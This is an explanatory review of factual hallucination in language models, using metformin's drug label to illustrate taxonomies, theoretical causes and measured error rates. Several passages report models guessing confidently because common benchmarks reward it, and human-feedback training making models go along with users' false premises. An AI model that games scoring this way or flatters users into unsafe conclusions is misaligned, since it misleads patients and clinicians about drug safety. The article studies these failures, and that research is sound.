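# Factual hallucination in large language models in high-stakes domains: the case of pharmaceuticals

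## What is a fact-conflicting hallucination?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Some of what LLMs write is false, yet it reads as fluently as what is true. Researchers use the term hallucination for output that a model presents as fact although it is false or unsupported by the material the model was given. A fact-conflicting hallucination is one that contradicts established knowledge about the world.

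Much of the established knowledge about a medicine is in its drug label, the regulator-approved document on its uses, doses, warnings and interactions. One example is metformin, a common tablet for type 2 diabetes. Its current US label, as reproduced in PrescriberPoint's *Metformin Hydrochloride (metformin hydrochloride tablet)*, sets an adult starting dose of 500 mg twice a day or 850 mg once a day, and a maximum of 2,550 mg a day. It also sets limits by kidney function, measured as the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), roughly the volume of blood the kidneys filter each minute. The label rules out metformin below an eGFR of 30 and advises against starting it between 30 and 45.

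Those limits are fairly recent. Regulators keep monitoring a medicine after it reaches the market, and collecting and assessing reports of harm from that period is called pharmacovigilance. In the United States, doctors and patients send such reports to a programme called MedWatch. New evidence can make a label stricter or less strict. In April 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed metformin's label after reviewing studies of patients with mild to moderate kidney impairment. According to *Metformin and Chronic Kidney Disease (CKD)*, an interview from the US government's diabetes and kidney institute (NIDDK), the old label warned against the drug for men whose blood level of creatinine, a waste product, was at or above 1.5 mg/dL and for women at or above 1.4 mg/dL. The warning was meant to prevent lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

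### How a model produces a statement

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of many small steps:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it responds. To take an example with invented figures, if the text so far is "Metformin is contraindicated in patients with an eGFR below", a model might give "30" a probability of 0.8, "45" a probability of 0.1 and "60" a little less. If the program always takes the most likely token, it writes "30". If it samples in proportion to the probabilities, as many systems do, it will occasionally write "60", and the sentence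 will sound just as confident.

A model can state facts without a document in its prompt. For example, *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) notes that a model given "The capital of Hungary is" will probably continue with "Budapest", because it has memorised the fact from its training data. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone. Larger models have more of it, and they recall frequently repeated facts better than rare ones.

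A model combines what it memorised in training with what it reads in the prompt. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) illustrates this with a puzzle that pairs Einstein with Germany and Newton with England, then asks for Marie Curie. The prompt shows that the question is about nationality, but the model has to recall the answer from its weights. Similarly, when a user gives a patient's kidney result and asks about metformin, the model has to recall the rule for using the drug at that level of kidney function.

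### Three kinds of conflict

The most widely used classification of hallucinations comes from the survey *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li et al., 2023), which sorts them by what the output conflicts with. For example, a doctor might paste a note on a patient with an eGFR of 52 into a model and ask for a summary and advice on metformin.

- If the summary gives the eGFR as 25, the hallucination is input-conflicting: the output departs from what the user supplied.
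- If the answer rules metformin out below an eGFR of 30 and later advises patients at 25 to continue on a lower dose, it is context-conflicting: the model contradicts its own earlier text.
- If the answer states that the US label forbids metformin to anyone with an eGFR below 60, it is fact-conflicting.

These kinds of hallucination overlap. Two contradictory statements about a drug cannot both be true, so the self-contradicting answer also contains a fact-conflicting statement, which is the advice to continue at 25.

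The survey's definition of fact-conflicting hallucination has broadened since 2023. The early wording, preserved in a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, covered content "not faithful to established world knowledge". The journal version (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds anything that established knowledge cannot verify. Zhang, Li and colleagues include all unverifiable content because a single rule is easier to apply, though they acknowledge that such content is not always harmful. For medicines, the narrower definition is more useful because it separates claims that a reader can look up and refute, such as a false dose limit, from claims that are only unsupported. A remark that most people find metformin easiest to remember at breakfast may lack any source, but no label contradicts it.

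Zhang and colleagues also explain that research concentrates on fact-conflicting errors because they cause more problems in practice and because there is often no single authoritative reference to check them against. Drug labels help with the lack of a reference, but only for questions they cover.

Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, in *MEDHALU* (2026), applied the three kinds of hallucination to 2,077 health questions, 690 of them mainly about medicines. One of their fact-conflicting answers blames pneumonia on cold air and dairy products. They define an input-conflicting answer as one that deviates from the user's query, but their instructions to models acting as judges describe it as one that deviates from the correct answer. Under the second definition, nearly every factual error is also input-conflicting. Counts of hallucination types from different studies are therefore comparable only if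 the definitions match.

### Factuality and faithfulness

Factuality is an answer's agreement with the world, while faithfulness is its agreement with the text the model was given, whether or not that text is true. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) bases its taxonomy on this distinction. It classifies contradictions of known facts and fabrications, such as an extinct "Parisian tiger", as factuality hallucinations. It classifies ignored instructions, departures from the supplied text and faulty logic as faithfulness hallucinations.

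The older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination cause some confusion here. Alansari and Luqman (2025) explain in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source text, while an extrinsic one adds something the source does not contain, which may well be true.

An answer can meet either of the two standards without meeting the other. In each row below, the user supplies a metformin label and asks the model to state the label's kidney limit.

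| Label supplied | Answer | True today? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Contraindicated below an eGFR of 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Pre-2016 | Contraindicated in men with creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more | No | Yes |
| Pre-2016 | Contraindicated below an eGFR of 30 | Yes | No |
| Current | Contraindicated below an eGFR of 60 | No | No |

In the second row, the model has correctly copied an outdated label, so checking the answer against that source would find no error. But the answer would wrongly exclude people who may now take metformin. According to the NIDDK interview, the 2016 change made about a million more people eligible. Old labels are also easy to find. A copy on Medthority, a site for healthcare professionals, uses the old wording and lists "renal disease or renal dysfunction" as a contraindication.

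In the third row, the model has corrected its source without saying so. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this behaviour in *Harmful Factuality* by replacing names and other details in 1,000 Wikipedia texts with wrong ones, then asking models to summarise, rephrase or answer questions about the altered texts. When GPT-4o wrote summaries, it replaced the planted detail with the true one in 5.35% of cases. The rate was 11.81% for details in the first quarter of a text and 0.97% for those in the last quarter. Larger models generally did this more often, presumably because they have more knowledge. The texts were encyclopaedic, so the percentages may not apply to clinical documents.

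A patient who wants to know whether a tablet is safe may welcome a silent correction, but in pharmacovigilance it can destroy evidence. Suppose a report records that a patient took 5,000 mg of metformin a day, about twice the maximum, and a model summarising it writes 500 mg. The summary looks more plausible than the report but omits the overdose. Someone processing reports of harm needs faithfulness to the source first, with any doubts about it noted separately, while someone answering a question about treatment needs an answer that is true under the current label.

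### Hard cases

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, offer a way to make these choices explicit. An evaluator must name a reference world W (what counts as true), a view V (what the model could see) and a conflict policy P (which source prevails when sources disagree). Each claim c in an answer to the input x is then true, false or unknown. The answer hallucinates if at least one claim is false:

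there is a c in C(y) such that T(x, c) = false, under W and P

where C(y) is the set of claims in the answer y and T is the rule that assigns the verdicts. In the second row of the table, the answer passes if W is the supplied label and fails if W is the label now in force.

The literature divides most sharply over facts that have changed. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as inconsistency with the training data or the input. If a model trained up to September 2023 names Tokyo rather than Paris as the latest Summer Olympics host, the paper counts the answer as factually wrong but not hallucinated, because it matches what the model learned. This distinction is useful because the two errors need different remedies. A model that declines to answer when unsure will invent less, but its knowledge will still be out of date. For medicines, however, the definition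 is hard to use. A pharmacist cannot inspect the training data of a commercial model, and a patient who follows a withdrawn recommendation is no safer because it was once correct. A statement that contradicts the current label is therefore best counted as fact-conflicting when the model presents it as current.

Whether a statement counts as a fact-conflicting hallucination therefore depends on the date of the reference used to check it, and Liu and colleagues recommend a bounded, versioned reference. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan, which a European urology guideline recommended considering in 2024 for some patients with advanced urothelial cancer. The 2025 update no longer presents it as a recommended option, so the same statement about the drug could be right in 2024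 and wrong in 2025. Test questions can become outdated too, yet *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) notes that most evaluations still assume medical knowledge does not change.

When a fact changes, a model may also mix the old version with the new. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested models on 1,709 revisions to clinical guidelines and found that some answers blended old and new guidance, even when the model was given the new text. For example, a model might rule out metformin "below an eGFR of 30 or above a creatinine of 1.5", although only the eGFR limit is current.

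Authorities sometimes disagree, even on small points. The FDA dates its approval of metformin to 1995, while the NIDDK interview gives 1994. The conflict policy then decides which date counts as correct, and Liu and colleagues admit that the choice can be subjective. Bang and colleagues would not call either answer a hallucination as long as something in the training data supports it. Other questions are still open. According to the NIDDK interview, nobody yet knows whether patients with more advanced kidney disease should take a reduced dose of metformin. If a model suggests a lower dose, we can't yet tell whether it is right, but if it asserts that experts agree on a lower dose, that claim is false.

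Omissions are harder to classify. Suppose a user asks whether a relative with failing kidneys can take metformin, and the model replies only that adults usually start on 500 mg twice a day with meals. The reply matches the label but leaves out the warning about kidney function. Clinicians would call this an error of omission (leaving out something needed) rather than an error of commission (recommending something harmful). Zhang and colleagues class incompleteness as a separate problem from hallucination, and Liu and colleagues' test checks only the claims an answer makes. Such an omission can do as much damage as a false statement, but a check for false statements will miss it. However, leaving out a qualification can also make a claim false. "Metformin is safe in kidney disease" is false because the label permits the drug only above a threshold of kidney function.

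A false premise from the user works in a similar way. Someone writes that their mother's eGFR is 20, "which is fine for metformin", and asks for the starting dose. The reply "500 mg twice a day" is faithful to the question and repeats a correct line of the label, but it wrongly implies that she can take the drug. Liu and colleagues count claims that an output implies, so by that standard the reply is fact-conflicting. This seems right for medicines, since the person asking will act on the implication. If the user had instead asked what a document with this error states, the model should attribute the error to the document and point it out.

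Critics of the word "hallucination" point out that in medicine it means perceiving something that is absent, and a language model perceives nothing. Some writers prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for filling gaps in memory with invented detail. The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue for "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without concern for the truth. Liu and colleagues think "hallucination" is too entrenched to replace realistically, and most of the technical literature still uses it.

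### What "without retraining" means

Pre-training sets a model's weights by teaching it to predict the next token across a vast body of text, and later stages of training adjust them using example answers and human preferences. A method reduces hallucinations without retraining if it leaves the weights unchanged. It can change the prompt, supply documents, check the answer, let the system decline to answer, intervene in the calculation while the model generates text, or put a person in charge of the result. This definition excludes fine-tuning, which trains the model further on selected examples, and knowledge editing, which rewrites particular facts directly in the weights. Surveys classify methods differently. Alansari and Luqman separate prompting, retrieval and reasoning methods from those that alter the model, whereas *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) distinguishes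 preventing errors through better data and training from mitigating them once the model has produced an output.

Hospitals, drug companies and patients have practical reasons to prefer methods of this kind. Most of them use commercial models whose weights they cannot see or edit. Some vendors sell fine-tuning as a service, but Bang and colleagues cite evidence that teaching a model new facts this way can encourage it to hallucinate. Labels also change too often to retrain a model each time. One FDA decision in 2016 applied to every metformin product, including 21 brand names and many generics, and about 14.4 million Americans had filled a prescription for one of them in 2014. Pre-training runs over trillions of tokens, so repeating it for each such decision would be far too expensive, while replacing one file in a collection of labels costs almost nothing.

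Supplying the new label does not change a model's weights, so one that learned the old creatinine rule still retains it. *Memory vs. Context?* found that the wording of a question can substantially change how far a model relies on what it has memorised.

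## Why do language models state false facts about drugs?

Some false statements about medicines come directly from a model's training text. For example, metformin's old creatinine limit was in force for about twenty years, so a lot of text still repeats it. But a model would make mistakes even if all its training text were true and current. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give the best-known explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They argue that pre-training makes some errors unavoidable, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward models for guessing. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

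### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai and colleagues describe a simpler task than writing, the Is-It-Valid problem, in which a program reads a statement such as "the maximum dose of metformin is 2,550 mg a day" and only has to label it valid or invalid. A model that writes only true statements has in effect solved this problem for everything it might write, so writing true statements is at least as hard as judging them. Researchers have studied errors in such two-way judgements for decades, and the same causes produce errors in writing.

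To make the comparison exact, the paper divides all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. The test for judging is an equal mix of statements from the training distribution and random picks from E. Any language model can act as the judge. If it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the verdict is "valid", and otherwise it is "invalid". The theorem is then:

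err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_iiv is the share of the test that it misjudges. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements it rates above the threshold and the share of real text that those statements make up.

The factor of 2 arises because half of the test statements are true and half are false. A false statement that the judge accepts makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the writing errors as to the judging errors. The judge may also reject some true statements because the model gives each of them a very low probability. If these make up 10% of real text, they make up 5% of the test. A calibrated model also puts about 10% of its own probability on statements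 below the threshold. The true statements among them have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, since each gets no more than 1/|E|, and the rest of the 10% goes to false statements.

Calibration means the same here as in weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Pre-training pushes a model towards calibration by penalising it for giving low probabilities to text that people wrote. If scaling all the model's higher probabilities up or down by a common factor would reduce that penalty, further training can still lower it. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the penalty with respect to that factor, so δ should be close to zero once training has settled. Later training can undo this calibration. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

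### Facts that appear once

The theorem implies more errors for facts that don't follow a pattern. Models rarely misspell words because spelling is mostly regular, but they can't work out a person's birthday from other facts. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Drug doses are partly predictable, since related drugs sometimes have similar doses, but a model can't infer metformin's maximum daily dose of 2,550 mg from the drug's name.

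For facts with no pattern, the minimum error rate is roughly the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears nowhere else in the training text. The idea goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If someone copies dose statements at random from medical texts, and 20% of the statements so far concern a drug that has come up only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next one will concern a drug that hasn't come up. A model can't have learned the dose of a drug that is absent from its training text, but a calibrated model still answers about as often as that text does, so nearly all its answers about these drugs will be wrong. The errors therefore fall mainly on facts missing from the training text. The model may well have memorised the facts that appear once, which are counted only to estimate how many are missing.

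Kalai and Vempala proved an early version of this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover prompts or the answer "I don't know". The current theorem covers both. With N training examples, and with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows.

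Take a training text with 1,000 dose statements, 200 of which give a dose that appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, so the short version of the result is that the model will get at least 20% of dose questions wrong. That reading depends on several assumptions:

- The training text contains no false doses.
- Each drug has one correct dose, which is unrelated to the doses of other drugs and which everyone writes in the same way.
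- People ask about drugs in the same proportions as the text mentions them.
- The model is calibrated, which in practice means that it has had no training beyond pre-training.
- The training text is very large, and each question has many possible wrong answers.

The last assumption fails in this example. With N = 1,000, the third term alone is about 2.4, so the exact bound is far below zero and rules out no error rate. In the table, the singleton rate stays at 20%, each drug has 99 possible wrong doses, and calibration is perfect.

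| Training examples (N) | Third term | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.42 | None |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 6.2% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 16.5% |

Real doses come in a few standard sizes, which weakens the bound further. If only ten wrong doses are plausible, the term 2/m is 0.2, which cancels the singleton rate of 20%. That rate also assumes that the 1,000 counts training examples, not different facts. If the text instead contains 1,000 different facts, 200 of them stated once and 800 stated five times each, there are 4,200 training examples and the singleton rate is only 4.8%.

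The 20% is therefore an idealised figure for a very large text, and it does not predict how often a particular chatbot will be wrong. The argument is more useful for identifying which facts a model is likely to get wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about national capitals, which appear very often in text. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments largely confirm the link between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration. One exception is references, which models often invent even though books and articles tend to be mentioned several times each. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does, and the same may well apply to dose tables.

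### Tests that reward guessing

After pre-training, developers train a model further, partly to stop it stating falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues' second claim explains why this has only partly worked. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of the ten influential tests they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rate it below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

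The table below shows how this distorts the ranking of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The first three columns are from Kalai and colleagues, and the last column gives the score after subtracting one point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score per 100 questions with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
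| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. The difference seems to come from guessing rather than knowledge. When the instructions specified no penalty for errors, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

The proposed remedy is to put a confidence threshold t into the question and penalise errors accordingly. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

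p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points and the expected score simplifies to 10p − 9. Suppose a model is 80% sure of each of ten drug doses and states them all. It can expect eight points for the correct ones and a loss of 18 for the two wrong ones, a total of −10. It would do better to decline all ten. At 95% confidence, each answer is worth half a point on average, so the model should answer.

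| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 50% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 | −1 | 0.5 |

In February 2026 the researchers tried the rule on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added a safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. On the ordinary test, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered the accuracy of all four models, in Gemini's case from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared about the headline score would have left it out. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

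This is good evidence that common tests favour guessing, but weaker evidence that the tests keep hallucination going, since the paper does not measure how much of any model's behaviour results from developers pursuing those scores. The rule also treats all errors alike, although overstating a maximum dose is usually more dangerous than understating it by the same amount. Kalai and colleagues accept that how serious an error is depends on the context, and that users seldom state a threshold.

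### How a model recognises a name

Rewarding a model for abstaining only helps if something inside it distinguishes the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal using sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into many separate features. They found features that indicate whether the model recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. By changing the strength of these features, they could change whether a chat model refused to answer, even though they had trained the autoencoders on its base version. The features seem to work by interfering with attention heads, the components that normally carry facts about a name to the point where the model writes its answer.

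A model can recognise a drug's name without having learned a particular fact about the drug. Its training data will mention metformin many thousands of times, but may never mention metformin's interaction with some rarely used drug. If recognising the name is part of what makes a model answer, confident mistakes are likely when a question concerns an obscure interaction of a well-known drug. This is an inference, since the study's examples do not concern medicines.

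Models differ widely in how they treat names that don't exist. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test of 57 models on 200 invented microbe species, with an explicit option to answer "NA" for an unknown species. Individual models still classified between 0.5% and 92% of the invented species. Drug names may be harder for models to handle than microbe names, because part of an unfamiliar drug name often has a meaning.

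### Causes specific to medicines

Language models may state false facts about a drug because its name resembles those of other drugs. The World Health Organization standardises many name endings to signal a drug's class, so a name that ends in "-cillin" usually belongs to an antibiotic related to penicillin. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) attached real endings to invented stems, producing names such as "dimicillin", and asked ten models about them. Models tended to describe these invented drugs as real members of the class, and did so much less often when the ending was invented too. Two models with extra medical training, Meditron3-7B and HuatuoGPT, were among the worst. However, in two models that the researchers tested more closely, few endings had this effect consistently across ten different stems.

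They also measured how far a model relies on the ending of a real drug's name. Their affix score compares the model's probability of choosing the right definition for three names:

affix score = (p(invented stem, real ending) − p(both invented)) / (p(real name) − p(both invented))

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gives the right definition a probability of 0.95 for "ampicillin", 0.75 for "dimicillin", which shares only the ending, and 0.15 for the meaningless "dimiglimto". The ending alone raises the probability by 0.60 and the full name raises it by 0.80, so the score is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. The ending therefore accounts for three quarters of the model's apparent knowledge of ampicillin. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the ending was the main source for 206 of 653 real drugs, while 157 depended mainly on the whole name. For another 250, the model could not reliably distinguish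 the real name from nonsense.

Inferring a drug's class from the ending of its name often works, which makes the errors hard to notice. Mo and colleagues found that models sometimes attribute the properties of one drug to another with the same ending, and rarely indicate that they are relying on the name. US regulators took phenformin, a relative of metformin, off the market in the 1970s because it caused lactic acidosis. A model that confused the two could greatly overstate metformin's danger. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) reports that models also rely too heavily on names when identifying the ingredients of Chinese drugs.

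Most drugs have one generic name and several brand names, so facts about a single drug appear under different names. *Language models are surprisingly fragile to drug names in biomedical benchmarks* (Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called RABBITS, which swaps brand and generic names in existing medical exam questions and compares a model's scores before and after. A model that treated the two names as the same drug would do equally well on both versions, but the models tested generally scored lower after the swap. Newer models may do better.

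Patients and professionals also see different drug names. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) counted the names models used when recommending three psychiatric drugs. Among answers that mentioned sertraline, an antidepressant, the brand name Zoloft appeared in 16.5% of those for clinicians and 35.3% of those for patients. For lisdexamfetamine (Vyvanse), the figures were 67.1% and 85.0%. The study did not check whether the advice was accurate, but these figures mean that a test using only generic names leaves out much of what patients read.

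Models recall facts less well when they are rare in text, as facts about rarely prescribed drugs tend to be. Even for a common drug, some kinds of fact are much rarer than others. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) checked how often Wikipedia articles and research abstracts named the conditions that each of 574 drugs treats and the conditions that rule it out (contraindications). It compared each drug only with itself, so that famous drugs with long articles would not distort the result. The texts named 29.0% of the uses and 15.9% of the contraindications. For a typical drug, the odds that the text named a use were 2.19 times the odds that it named a contraindication. Official drug labels covered both equally well.

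Models showed the same gap. Rayeed and colleagues asked five Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights, to pick the right condition from five options. The largest model was 18.3 percentage points more accurate than the smallest on uses, but only 5.0 points more accurate on contraindications, where accuracy stayed close to the 20% expected from random guessing. These models are small, and the largest commercial ones were trained on more text and retain more of it. Still, the finding fits the statistical argument well, and it is worrying because knowing contraindications protects patients. One example in the study is ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic that people with the muscle disease myasthenia gravis must not take.

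**Revised labels.** A model's training text stops at a fixed date, the knowledge cutoff, as *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains. Any label change after that date is missing from the weights. Changes shortly before the cutoff can also lead to errors, because other texts take time to catch up. Rayeed and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which more than a third of Wikipedia's drug articles still lacked an update a year after an FDA safety warning. The Kalai bound does not cover such errors, since it assumes that the training text is true. Repetition in the training text usually makes a model more accurate, but it has the opposite effect for outdated facts, because the model learns the old rule more firmly the more often it appears.

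Many of the medical errors not caused by missing or outdated knowledge are failures of reasoning, which *HalluGuard* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats as a separate source of hallucination. Fine-tuning on human feedback can also cause errors because it encourages models to go along with the user, as *A practical risk framework* describes. A model trained this way is less likely to correct a false premise about a parent's kidney function.

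### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim to prove that every language model must hallucinate. They treat a model as a computable function, meaning a procedure that always finishes and returns an answer, and the truth as a function that assigns one correct answer to every possible question. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question incorrectly.

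The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models in a table, with a separate row for each stage of each model's training, and list all possible questions across the top. Then define the truth so that it differs from the first model on the first question, from the second model on the second question, and so on. With three models and yes-or-no questions, the table might look like this:

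| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes | **Yes** | No |
| Model 3 | No | No | **No** |
| Truth, as constructed | No | No | Yes |

Each model is wrong at least once, on the question in bold. The same construction works for an infinite list of models if a computer could generate the list, and all current models belong to such a list. A stronger version makes the truth on each question differ from the answers of every model listed so far, so each model is wrong on infinitely many questions. More training data would not help, because the proof holds for any finite amount.

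The mathematics is sound, but it has little bearing on medicines. The proof chooses the correct answers specifically to make the models on its list wrong, whereas the metformin label was not written for that purpose. The theorem also doesn't show how often a model will be wrong on the questions people actually ask, and drug labels contain a finite number of facts, which a computer can store. The definition of hallucination matters most, because f allows only one correct answer to each question, so a model that replies "I don't know" has also hallucinated unless that is the correct answer.

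Kalai and colleagues dispute that hallucination is inevitable. They describe a system that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, so in their view hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which imitate the distribution of their training text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also argues that hallucination is avoidable because models can abstain when they are uncertain. The two sides define hallucination differently, so both results can be true. For medicines, it is more sensible to use Kalai and colleagues' definition, which does not count abstaining as hallucination, since a patient who hears "I don't know, ask your pharmacist" has not received a false fact.

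The theorem on judging and writing implies that a model that abstains enough to make no errors on unlearnable facts can't be calibrated to its training text, so later training or an outside system has to change its behaviour. Abstaining also limits what the model can say. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) studies this trade-off between avoiding false output and producing the full range of true output. A database of current labels could give metformin's eGFR limit without error, as long as someone kept it up to date, but it couldn't tell a patient with an eGFR of 40 who already takes metformin and has just started two other drugs whether the combination is safe. A language model will usually attempt an answer, and whether it should depends on how well it can detect its own uncertainty.

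## How often do language models get drug facts wrong?

Published error rates for questions about medicines range from about 2% to about 70%. *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* (Siebielec and Raciborski, 2026) tested four chatbots on 90 multiple-choice questions about vaccination, and Gemini got about 2% of them wrong. *RxSafeBench* (2025) tested models in simulated medical consultations, and even GPT-4, the best commercial model on the drug interaction cases, got about 70% of those cases wrong. GPT-4 is an old model, but the tests also require different skills. A chatbot that can pick the right fact from a list may still fail to notice during a conversation that two of a patient's medicines interact.

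### Counting claims or counting answers

Even for a single task, the error rate depends on the unit that researchers count. Suppose a model answers a question about metformin with these ten claims:

1. Metformin treats type 2 diabetes.
2. It comes as a tablet.
3. Adults can start on 500 mg twice a day.
4. They can also start on 850 mg once a day.
5. They should take it with meals.
6. The maximum is 2,550 mg a day.
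7. Metformin can cause lactic acidosis.
8. Lactic acidosis is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.
9. The US label advises against starting metformin at an eGFR between 30 and 45.
10. The label rules metformin out below an eGFR of 20.

Only the last claim is false, since the real limit is 30. This means 10% of the claims are false, but 100% of the answers contain a false claim. Neither rate reflects that the false claim is also the one most likely to hurt somebody, such as a patient with an eGFR of 25.

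The relation between the two rates depends on how the errors are spread across answers. The table below uses an example of ten answers with ten claims each, where 10% of all claims are false.

| Spread of the errors | False claims | Answers with a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| All in one answer | 10% | 10% |
| At random | 10% | About 65% |
| One in each answer | 10% | 100% |

The middle row comes from the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that a claim is false and n is the number of claims in an answer. If 1% of claims are false, about 10% of ten-claim answers contain at least one error, compared with 26% of thirty-claim answers. A model that makes more claims per answer will therefore score worse on the second measure, even if each claim is just as reliable.

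OpenAI has used both measures. The website Aigazine reports these figures from OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which tested models on prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT conversations:

| Model | False claims | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The first rate fell by 47% from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, and the second fell by 34%. The prompts were not specifically about health, and OpenAI has since replaced all three models.

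The error rate also depends on how researchers count "I don't know". In the SimpleQA results described earlier, GPT-5-mini answered 20.8% of all questions incorrectly, which is 57% of the questions it attempted. If "I don't know" also counts as an error, the rate is 84%.

Many papers leave this choice unclear. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) examined 91 papers on hallucination from five major conferences. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

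### Multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice tests are easy to mark and leave little room for disagreement. Huang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*, gave five chatbots 480 questions from China's 2024 pharmacist licensing examination. Two pharmacists independently recorded the 2,400 answers and agreed on 99.4% of them. All five models reached the 60% pass mark.

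| Model (April 2026) | All questions | Clinical drug knowledge | Questions with several right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi 2.6 | 89.6% | 93.3% | 75.0% |
| Doubao 2.0 | 89.0% | 95.0% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.3% | 93.3% | 70.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 77.9% | 84.2% | 62.5% |
| ChatGPT 5.4 | 72.5% | 81.7% | 67.5% |

The clinical part of the exam covers uses, contraindications, side effects and interactions, so it is the part most like a drug label. Models did worst on questions with several right answers, where they scored nothing unless they chose exactly the right set. Guessing and elimination help less on these questions, but the exam has only 40 of them. Each model answered every question just once, so the three-question gap between Kimi and Doubao is little evidence that one is more accurate than the other.

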